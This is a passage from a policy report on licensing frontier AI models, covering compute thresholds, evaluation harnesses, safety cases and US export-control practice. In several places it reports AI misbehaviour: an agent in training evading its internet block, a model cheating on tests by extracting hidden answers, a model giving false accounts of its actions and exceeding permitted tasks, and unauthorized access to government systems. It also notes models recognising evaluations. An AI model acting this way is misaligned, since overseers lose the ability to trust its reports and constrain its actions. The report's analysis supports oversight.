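A license limited to a few frontier developers wouldn't affect thousands of app makers directly, but it could have an indirect effect like the one in the study of websites, which made the market more concentrated by dropping small suppliers. If Teller could be penalized for using an improperly licensed model, it might buy only from the best-known developer, even if a smaller one had a valid license. A public list of current licenses, with protection for customers who relied on it, would remove most of the reason to avoid smaller developers.

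### India's two-week rule

India briefly tried a permission requirement with no threshold. On March 1, 2024, its technology ministry advised platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), the ministry acted after Google's Gemini chatbot answered a journalist's question about the prime minister, with national elections approaching. Platforms also had to label AI systems as fallible and show users a pop-up warning about possible errors.

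The advisory did not specify how much testing was enough. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that the advisory lacked uniform definitions for terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet". Developers couldn't tell whether they needed permission, and since every new model is under-tested in some sense, a cautious developer would have had to request permission for each one.

Startups were furious, according to ISAS's *India's Nimble AI Approach*. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" in a post quoted by IPRMENTLAW. Swarajya reported that a minister then said it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to startups. But the advisory contained no clear exemption, and IAPP reports that this mismatch with the minister's comments caused more confusion.

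On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that kept the labels and pop-ups but dropped the permission requirement and a duty to send status reports to the government. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) suggests that industry's concerns prompted the change.

India's experience shows how quickly an unclear rule can lose political support. The minister said the permission requirement was aimed at a few large developers, but the ministry dropped it for everyone when it could have kept it for them. The rule lasted two weeks, which is too short to show how it would have affected Indian startups.

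### How many models a threshold catches

With a compute threshold, developers at least know in advance whether they need a license, but the threshold can cover far more models than lawmakers intended. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the newest from mid-2025. It couldn't rule out that another 22 had also reached that level. It estimated that two had passed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels the Claude figure speculative.

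*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow to 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent chance that the true number falls between 45 and 148. For 10^25 FLOP, it forecasts 165 models, with a range of 103 to 306. Kumar and Manning projected how much computing the world would use for AI, then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in past years.

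Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 528 in its optimistic one. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement that numbers will rise quickly is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

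Epoch's middle forecast implies about 68 new models a year between 2027 and 2030. If reviewing each one took ten officials six months, the licensing office would need 340 reviewers. The workload could be larger, because Epoch counts models built from the same big training run, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one, and a law might require a license for each.

The office would also have trouble spotting developers that failed to apply. When a company doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores, and those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An official using it would have wrongly accused the developer of crossing the European threshold. Records from the developer or its cloud company are much better evidence, which is another reason to require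 cloud companies to keep them.

### The 2024 debate over compute

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that governments had chosen compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations without scientific support. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She observed that small models were improving quickly and that nobody could predict well which abilities would appear at a given amount of compute. She preferred a threshold that adjusts automatically and combines compute with other measures, perhaps so that the riskiest 5 to 10 percent of models get extra scrutiny.

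Heim and Koessler accept much of this. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting its training data, which usually gives it more abilities, which usually brings more risk. Each step is imperfect, so compute is a very crude guide to risk. But they think every alternative is worse for deciding whom to look at first. Compute is easy to estimate in advance and to verify, and it is hard to cut without making the model weaker. A developer could more easily avoid a threshold based on a test score by deliberately doing badly on the test.

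Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which developers must report and test their models, and use the test results to decide which safeguards to require. They also want higher compute thresholds for stricter duties. That is a reason to set a higher threshold for licensing than for registration, although their paper does not propose a license.

According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a registration rule that covers a harmless model by mistake creates extra paperwork for a company, but the same mistake in a rule that can block deployment might keep a useful product off the market. The government therefore needs to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a blocking rule more carefully. Much of Hooker's criticism thus applies more strongly to licensing than to the reporting rules that existed when she wrote.

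President Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was soon out of date. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that probably no existing model had passed it, so it applied only to models beyond the frontier of the time. Grok-3 passed it in February 2025.

### Getting a dangerous model from less training

**Distillation.** A developer can use a large model to teach a smaller one. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the student may be nearly as capable as its teacher even if training it takes fewer than 10^25 operations. If Larkfield trained the teacher, a good law would already have required Larkfield to get a license. The gap is worse when Orrin trains a student on L5 answers it bought, because Orrin gets much of the benefit of Larkfield's run while staying far below the threshold.

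Fine-tuning, or further training on specialized data, usually takes about 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model. The highest share Heim and Koessler knew of for a large model was about 14 percent. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26.

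Heim and Koessler would still count only the main training run. They argue that the research linking compute to performance covers only that run, and that fine-tuning adds little to the total. Measuring fine-tuning compute would also be impractical, because developers fine-tune the same model many times. To allow for later improvements, they would set the threshold according to what improved models can do, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin. They don't expect those improvements to lift a small model past one trained with far more compute. This is a reasonable way to compare developers, but it helps less with a fixed danger, since a small model that can help make a virus is dangerous even if a larger one is better at it.

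Biological models may be the most worrying gap, because specialized tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Epoch found no public biology model above 10^25. Biden's order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much compute without clearly posing a new danger. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences just under half of the training data.

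At the prices Heim and Koessler use, a training run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000. A university laboratory could pay for that from an ordinary grant, so requiring a $10 million license for such runs would end most academic work without reliably identifying the dangerous models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, because data quality matters more there. Licensing access to the most dangerous data, or inspecting genetic suppliers, as Guha and colleagues suggest, would burden far fewer researchers.

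**More computation at the time of use.** Models such as o1 do better when they use more computation to answer a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that someone could use this to make a model trained below a threshold perform as well as models trained above it. A law could count the computation used for each answer, but then whether a model needs a license would depend on how each customer uses it. Without a license, Larkfield could lawfully sell Teller a model for questions that need little computation, but not for questions that need a lot.

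Extra thinking eventually stops improving a model's answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. Heavy use also costs money each time and leaves billing records at a cloud company, so a license for access to computing power could catch some of the risky work that a training license misses.

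### How quickly a threshold becomes out of date

Even if nobody tries to avoid a threshold, models can fall below it because training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 after log 10 ÷ log *g* years. Estimates of *g* vary widely.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a gain of about 3 times a year between 2012 and 2023, much like Ansari's figure. At that rate, the tenfold drop takes 2.1 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025) used scores from many tests and found a gain of about 6 times a year, which shortens the time to 1.3 years.

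The fastest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model fell. The middle value across ability levels was 16 times a year, or a tenfold drop in 0.8 years, and a different way of averaging gave the 60 in the title. Scher warned that his quick analysis could contain serious mistakes. His figures include improvements after the main training run. Matching an existing model is also often easier than making the first one, especially with distillation, but the catch-up rate is what matters for a licensing law.

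L5 would lose its margin over the threshold much sooner, because Larkfield plans to use only three times the threshold. After one year at the slowest rate, Orrin could match L5 without needing a license. At Scher's middle rate, it would take less than five months. If Congress had to amend the law for each update, the law would fall behind at any of these rates.

Greater efficiency gives reasons both for and against lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that it makes a given amount of compute more dangerous, which favors a lower threshold, but also lets poorer developers reach a given level of ability. A lower threshold would then burden startups and academics and give the regulator more developers to oversee. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the total number of models covered by the end of 2028, from 81 to 165.

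### Foreign and open models

An American licensing law can't make a foreign developer apply before training a model abroad. It could bar Northgate from hosting an unlicensed foreign model and Teller from building products with it, but a criminal who had downloaded the weights could ignore both bans.

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months, and Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag varies by ability, so an open model might match L5 on general tests while being much worse at designing proteins. Even so, such a short lag limits what a license can achieve by holding back a single model. If the license delayed L5 by 7.2 months, the extra wait in Stern's study, an open model might match L5 before Larkfield could sell it.

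Such a delay would hurt an honest developer while giving the public little extra protection from that danger. Licensing could still be useful, since the law could require Larkfield to guard each new model before anyone else can build its equal. But long reviews are hard to justify unless the license also covers the developers of the open models, some of whom will be abroad or below the threshold.

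### Remedies and what they give up

Lawmakers have several ways to reduce the burden on small developers or close some of the gaps that let risky work through, but most of them ease one problem by making the other worse.

| Remedy | Mistake it reduces | Mistake it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties in a lower tier | Making mid-sized developers wait for permission they didn't need | Letting a dangerous model in the lower tier go ahead |
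| Exemption for small companies | Driving small developers out | Missing dangerous models from small teams |
| Fees scaled to revenue | Putting off applicants that can't pay | Undercharging rich developers that sell little, which can leave reviews short of money |
| Public help with compliance | Refusing or delaying safe models because of poor applications | Approving dangerous models whose developers learned to pass the published tests |
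| Thresholds revised by capability | Missing dangerous small models and burdening harmless large ones | Misclassifying models when the tests are wrong |

Tiers are the most useful starting point. Suppose the 20 middle developers in the earlier example only had to register, at $100,000 a year each. The total would be $2 million a year instead of $200 million, and the government would know which developers to watch. Some dangerous work would still get through, because a registered developer doesn't need approval to go ahead. But officials who know that a model exists can ask to test it.

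An exemption for small companies is harder to defend if it depends only on size. The bills before Congress already use revenue and spending to decide who is large, and a team with little of either can fine-tune an open model. Companies also change their behavior to stay exempt. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that unusually many French companies stopped growing just short of 50 employees, where a set of labor rules began. A developer could similarly end a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and spend the rest of its money on improvements that the law doesn't count. An exemption is safer if it covers paperwork and fees but still requires small companies to prevent theft and test for dangerous abilities.

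Scaling fees to revenue is fair but unlikely to change much. The FDA already charges small device makers a quarter of the standard fee for its strictest type of application. If $1 million of the $10 million cost of a license were a government fee and the rest went to testing and security, abolishing the fee would save a small developer only 10 percent. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford if, like one version of Orrin, it spends billions and sells almost nothing.

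Help with the other $9 million would matter more. The government could publish a model application, lend secure computers and run the expensive tests itself. Stern's results suggest that clear guidelines would also shorten the wait. Since developers will train their models to do well on any published test, the office should keep some tests secret but explain which abilities they cover. The staff who help applicants should not also decide on licenses, because officials may find it hard to refuse an application they helped write.

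Kumar and Manning consider one way to update the threshold, which is to tie it to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of that run. In their middle forecast, this would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. If each review took ten officials six months, the office would need about 75 reviewers instead of 340.

A threshold tied to the largest training run keeps the workload steady and is good at finding unfamiliar dangers in the newest models, but it is very bad at keeping control of a danger that officials already know about. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, so does the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability falls to a third. The ratio of the threshold to that compute therefore grows 12-fold in one year and 144-fold in two.

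Officials could instead add or remove models based on what the models can do, as they can under the European Union's AI Act. The Commission can bring in a model below 10^25, and the developer of a model above it can try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. An American law could similarly register models at 10^25, require a license at 10^26, and let the authority demand a license from any registered developer whose model showed a listed dangerous ability. The authority would need tests reliable enough to justify such a demand, and the law should let the developer challenge it.

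This would treat Orrin better than a lower threshold for everyone, since it would need a license only if there was evidence against its own model. But Orrin might learn that it needed a license only after it had spent its budget on training, with no money left for the $10 million application. Public help with compliance would do the most good at that point, and the law could let Orrin postpone the fees while it kept the model secure and off the market.

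## What a regulator can know before training, before deployment and afterwards

A regulator that licenses models based on what they can do needs good evidence of their abilities. The evidence gets better as a project goes on, but there is less time left to act on it. Officials know least about L5 when Larkfield applies to train it and most after millions of people have used it, when some of the harm may already have happened.

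### Before training

Larkfield can give the regulator a plan, an estimate of L5's training compute, details of its security and a forecast of what L5 will be able to do. The plan is only a statement of intent, and compute is a weaker guide to danger than it used to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to the extra computing that models now use on each answer and to the growing importance of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would therefore treat compute as a floor, so a smaller model would still face strict rules if tests found it dangerous.

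Officials can inspect security in advance, but they may miss weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back some large reinforcement learning runs, then restarted one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. On September 20, an agent in training there still got around its internet block and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

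The forecast is the hardest part to judge. Before a large run, developers can predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by training smaller models first. But a regulator cares about individual abilities, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that sudden changes in these break this kind of prediction. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Small differences between experiments also affected the results. On one test of common sense, scores improved steadily for one research group's models but rose and fell for another's.

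Careless technique may be part of the trouble. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many combinations of settings. They couldn't find a reliable trend with 4 or 16 combinations per model size, but they found an accurate one with 256. However, the trend was in loss, and they warn that small errors build up when researchers extend it to bigger models.

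*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results. The paper uses thousands of models to estimate, for each amount of compute, a score that 98 percent of models would not exceed, then checks the estimates against models from the following months. On four of six tests, the share of newer models that stayed within the estimated score was within two percentage points of 98 percent. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it. This is good evidence that compute limits what developers can get from a model in the short term. But the checks covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had used, and L5 may use more.

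Forecasts for the whole industry can be fairly good. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of the real software problems in a test called SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with simple tools would solve 54 percent. Anthropic reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast used release dates, which had predicted past scores better than compute had. A government could use such forecasts to decide when to hire staff, but not to determine which abilities L5 in particular will have.

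*Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes a method that is more useful for a training license. Researchers fine-tune smaller models on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier than it otherwise would, and use the results to predict whether it will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. To make this prediction for L5, at 3 × 10^26 training operations, Larkfield would need to fine-tune a model trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25. L5's predecessor might be big enough, and the regulator could require the experiment as part of the application. A worrying result would justify stronger security and an early test of a checkpoint. It would rarely justify refusing the license, unless the ability was so dangerous that nobody should build a model that has it.

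Forecasting is still hard even with results from checkpoints. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether AI models could predict the rest of a training run from its results so far. Across all the sources of runs, no forecaster beat the assumption that later results would match the latest one. When a run was about to level off, GPT-5.6 Sol still predicted an improvement 81 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did 85 percent of the time. A regulator using these models to watch L5 would get many false alarms.

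### One model, several scores

Officials can test L5 once it exists, but its score may depend heavily on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the first setup, Astra had to write notes and choose which ones to keep. In the second, it could keep its hidden reasoning between requests and use OpenAI's tools for shortening long conversations.

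The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With the second harness and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent, well above its best score with the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Astra's score came from the second harness and Sol's from the first.

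ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but suppose a law refused a license to any model that scored above 80 percent on a similar test of a dangerous skill. A model with L5's scores would get a license if tested with the first harness but not with the second. ARC Prize uses the first to compare companies' models on equal terms and the second to see what a model can do with its developer's features. The second result is closer to what a licensing authority needs to know, because customers and attackers would have those features too.

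Larkfield would probably argue for the first. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI objected to the setup and published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A high score on that benchmark is good publicity. If Larkfield could lose its license because of a high score, it would have just as strong a reason to defend a setup that made L5 look weak.

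How evaluators treat cheating can change a result even more. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if a law refused any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, or above 100 hours.

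| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 percent range | Limit of 24 hours | Limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | License | License |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Refusal | License |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Refusal | Refusal |

If a licensing law uses the usual scoring method, which counts cheating as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score and so is easier to license. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol scored 11.3 hours, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Officials might therefore treat Sol as nothing new. A licensing law should count frequent cheating as a warning sign in its own right.

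METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI shared. So a regulator can reach a reasonable judgment without a reliable score, but METR's judgment relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

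Despite these problems, tests can find faults serious enough to stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

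This is the best recent evidence for a deployment license, because the fault was in the model itself and showed up before the public had access. No inspection of OpenAI's plan before training would have found it. Opponents of licensing can point out that OpenAI found the fault and held back the model without a law. But OpenAI also set the safety standard itself and could have lowered it. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. Mint reports that one of these was persistence, since OpenAI wants its models to keep working on hard tasks without taking unauthorized steps to finish them. A competitor with the same test results might have chosen differently.

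According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the underlying model for later versions, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior. The retraining could work, but it might only teach the next version to behave well in tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in an evaluation. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behavior was obvious enough to detect, but said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less. Licensing officials shouldn't treat a clean second test as proof that a developer has fixed the fault. They would also want to see how the developer had retrained the model and whether it behaved well in situations the training hadn't included.

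Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute simulated attacks on software suppliers, Astra was more likely than Sol to attack without permission. Both results can be right because the tests put the models in different situations. An official who saw only OpenAI's result might have concluded that Astra would stay within its permitted limits in other situations too.

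### What a safety case can prove

Larkfield could combine all of this evidence in a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments usually used in such cases. Larkfield could argue that L5 cannot do serious harm, that its safeguards would prevent the harm, or that L5 is unlikely to attempt it. The first depends on test scores, which in turn depend on the harness. The second depends on the results of attempts to break the safeguards, and the third is weak if L5 can detect when it is being tested.

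A regulator also needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and companies' policies are little help. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. The scores partly reflect the researchers' judgment, and they measure what companies wrote, which may be less than what they do. But if Larkfield commits only to reducing "severe" risks to an "acceptable" level, the regulator can't use its policy to decide whether L5 passes.

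The regulator also has no accepted scientific standard to rely on. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable consensus on how to manage these risks, and say that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their models. A developer could therefore write a safety case that carefully addresses every danger it lists but omits the most important one.

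### Twenty applications a year

Suppose a regulator gets 20 applications a year, and one of them is for a dangerous model. The regulator's test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones. On average, the regulator will license 0.2 dangerous models a year, or one every five years, and refuse 1.9 safe ones. These figures are invented, and the table shows how changing them affects the results.

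| Case | Dangerous models licensed per year | Safe models refused per year | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.2 | 1.9 | 30% |
| Stricter pass mark: catches 95%, wrongly refuses 30% | 0.05 | 5.7 | 14% |
| Looser pass mark: catches 50%, wrongly refuses 2% | 0.5 | 0.38 | 57% |
| Five of the 20 models are dangerous | 1 | 1.5 | 73% |
| One of 200 models is dangerous | 0.2 | 19.9 | 4% |

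The stricter pass mark stops one more dangerous model about every seven years, and for each one the regulator refuses about 25 more safe models. That is worthwhile if "dangerous" means that the model could help someone start a pandemic, but not if it would only delete some customers' files. The last row shows the drawback of a low compute threshold. If the regulator examines 180 more models and all of them are safe, it stops no more dangerous models and wrongly refuses 18 more safe ones.

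A wrong approval is harder to correct than a wrong refusal, which does less harm if Larkfield can try again and loses two months of sales instead of the whole model.

In practice the regulator wouldn't know that its test catches 80 percent of dangerous models. With one application a year for a dangerous model, it would take many years to find out. A test that caught only 55 percent would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all of the first five, and if it did, officials would naturally believe it was excellent.

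### After deployment

Public use reveals rare failures that tests miss. If L5 does something dangerous once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has only a 1 percent chance of detecting it. In a service that handles 10 million requests a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

Extrapolating from a small test is unreliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability, among a much larger number of prompts, that a model would begin its reply with a word from a forbidden list. For each of the 11 models, the forecast was too low at some scale of use. A larger model isn't necessarily more predictable. At worst, the forecast was too low by a factor of 246 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, but only by a factor of 5 for the version with 1 billion.

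Records of how people use a model would therefore be very valuable to a regulator. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that usage statistics can measure risk well but may be hard to collect. Larkfield would have these records for its hosted service, and the license could require it to share summaries of them and any suspicious cases.

Incident reports arrive late when developers are slow to notice incidents or to disclose them. Fortune reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened, while Sanders's office puts the gap at nearly two weeks. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had accessed government websites and systems without permission in June. According to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have told the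 authorities sooner. A duty to report within 72 hours would help only if it also gave companies a reason to look for incidents. If the 72 hours started when the company discovered an incident, a company with poor monitoring would face fewer deadlines than one with good monitoring.

Public incident databases are useful for spotting patterns but aren't reliable enough to base a licensing decision on. The OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, states that OpenAI paused development of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a narrower pause, covering internal activities that didn't meet OpenAI's stricter security requirements. An official should check the developer's records before suspending a license.

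### Thirty days or ninety

Reviews of 30 and 90 days come up in the American debate that the next section covers. Epoch AI has found that a leading model keeps first place for a median of about 49 days. If L5 were the best model in the world on the day Larkfield finished it and kept first place for that long, it would have about 19 days left in first place after a 30-day review. After a 90-day review, a rival would have overtaken it about six weeks before anyone could buy it.

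That comparison assumes that only Larkfield has to wait. If all the leading developers waited equally long, they would keep their order, and customers would get each model later. Larkfield would lose its place only to developers the law doesn't cover, such as foreign ones, and a delay of a few weeks wouldn't necessarily put it behind even them. OpenAI told Fortune that safety work had already delayed Astra by several weeks, and the model still set records on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out.

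Thirty days is enough to run automated tests and try to break the safeguards, but too short for some of the most informative experiments. To find out whether L5 helps people make a weapon, researchers would compare how people with the model and people without it perform on a safe substitute task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that large studies of this kind can take months to plan, run and analyze. It suggests using studies of older models to work out how ordinary test scores relate to the danger a model adds, then estimating that danger for a new model from its scores. That would be much faster, but the estimate would change whenever the harness changed.

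A good compromise is to do most of the work before the formal review begins. *Certified Safe* proposes that the agency and the developer plan the tests during training, and a study with human participants could begin on a late checkpoint of the model. The review could then last 30 days for most developers and up to 90 for those whose results disagreed or whose tests found a listed danger.

### Staff and secrecy

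A shorter deadline doesn't reduce the work of reviewing a model. If ten people need 90 days for a review, finishing in 30 takes about 30 people, assuming they can divide the work neatly. Twenty applications a year would occupy about 50 people on average under either deadline. But if three applications arrived in the same week, the regulator would need 90 people at once to meet a 30-day deadline, compared with 30 for a 90-day deadline.

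The reviewers also have to know how to get the most out of a model. With a simple set of tools, Pimpale and colleagues got a score of about 33 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public setup got 62.2 percent from the same model. An office with mediocre staff could find a dangerous model half as capable as it is and license it in good faith, and the applicant would have no reason to complain.

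Outside testers can help, but secrecy limits what they can tell the public. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning and to a version of Sol without its usual guardrails. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published report. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

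A licensing law could fix this by giving testers the same access and direct contact with the government that the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers. Some results, such as instructions that got past a safeguard, should not be public. The authority could still publish the setup, the number of attempts and the reasons for its decision, which would have prevented the confusion over Astra's two scores.

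### Who has to prove what

In unclear cases, the side with the burden of proof loses. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been an unclear case under the hypothetical 24-hour limit, because METR's usual method gives a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours.

In August 2026, after testing its model Astra, OpenAI told Axios that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". "Critical" is OpenAI's term for the highest level of danger. The company treated that doubt as reason enough to expand its tests and tighten security. It later concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, but still released it with the most dangerous functions restricted. A regulator could likewise respond to doubt with conditions, such as a smaller group of customers or closer monitoring, and refuse only models that no condition would make safe.

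The burden of proof should probably also change with the stage. Requiring Larkfield to prove before training that L5 will be safe would amount to a ban, so then it should only have to prove that its security is good. Before deployment, Larkfield can test the finished model, so it is reasonable to require it to prove that L5 is safe. Once L5 is on sale and people rely on it, the authority should need some evidence of danger, but not certainty, to withdraw the license.

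### Fixed rules or broad principles

A fixed rule might require Larkfield to run a particular test in a particular way, while a broad principle might only require L5 to be safe and secure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that rules are clearer and easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage superficial compliance. Principles adapt better, but they leave companies less certain and cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, watching closely how companies carry them out, and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. More of the principles could become rules as people learn what works.

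Their advice depends on seven assumptions. Three are that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. Another is that developers' interests differ from the public's. Two more are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last is that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. Larkfield probably can, but Orrin might spend a large part of its budget on lawyers trying to find out what "safe" means.

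The advice also fails without the close supervision that Schuett and colleagues ask for. Stelling and colleagues found company policies full of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has done what it promised. An equally vague law would have the same problem, and a regulator with few experts would tend to accept whatever the largest developers already did.

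Some conditions can be fixed rules from the beginning because officials can check them. Larkfield should have to encrypt L5's weights, give testers full access, describe the harness for every score and report incidents by a deadline. For now, deciding whether L5's remaining risk is acceptable requires a principle and a written judgment. Scores can still help determine how much review a model needs. If a time horizon above 24 hours led to a longer review instead of an automatic refusal, a dispute over how to count cheating would delay Larkfield's license by some weeks but would not cause it to be refused.

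## The United States in 2026: government permission without a licensing law

In June 2026 the American government got two AI models taken off the market and asked a second company to hold back a third, although Congress had never passed a law on licensing AI. The government used export controls, a licensing system that Congress built for other purposes. The companies learned the rules from private letters and meetings, and accounts still conflict about what officials ordered and why.

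### From 90 days to 30

Officials started drafting an executive order after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported in May that the order could force developers to hand over new models 90 days before launch. The leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, made participation voluntary. Developers could give the government access for up to 90 days, though some companies had wanted 14. A disclaimer stated that nothing in that part of the order authorized a compulsory license.

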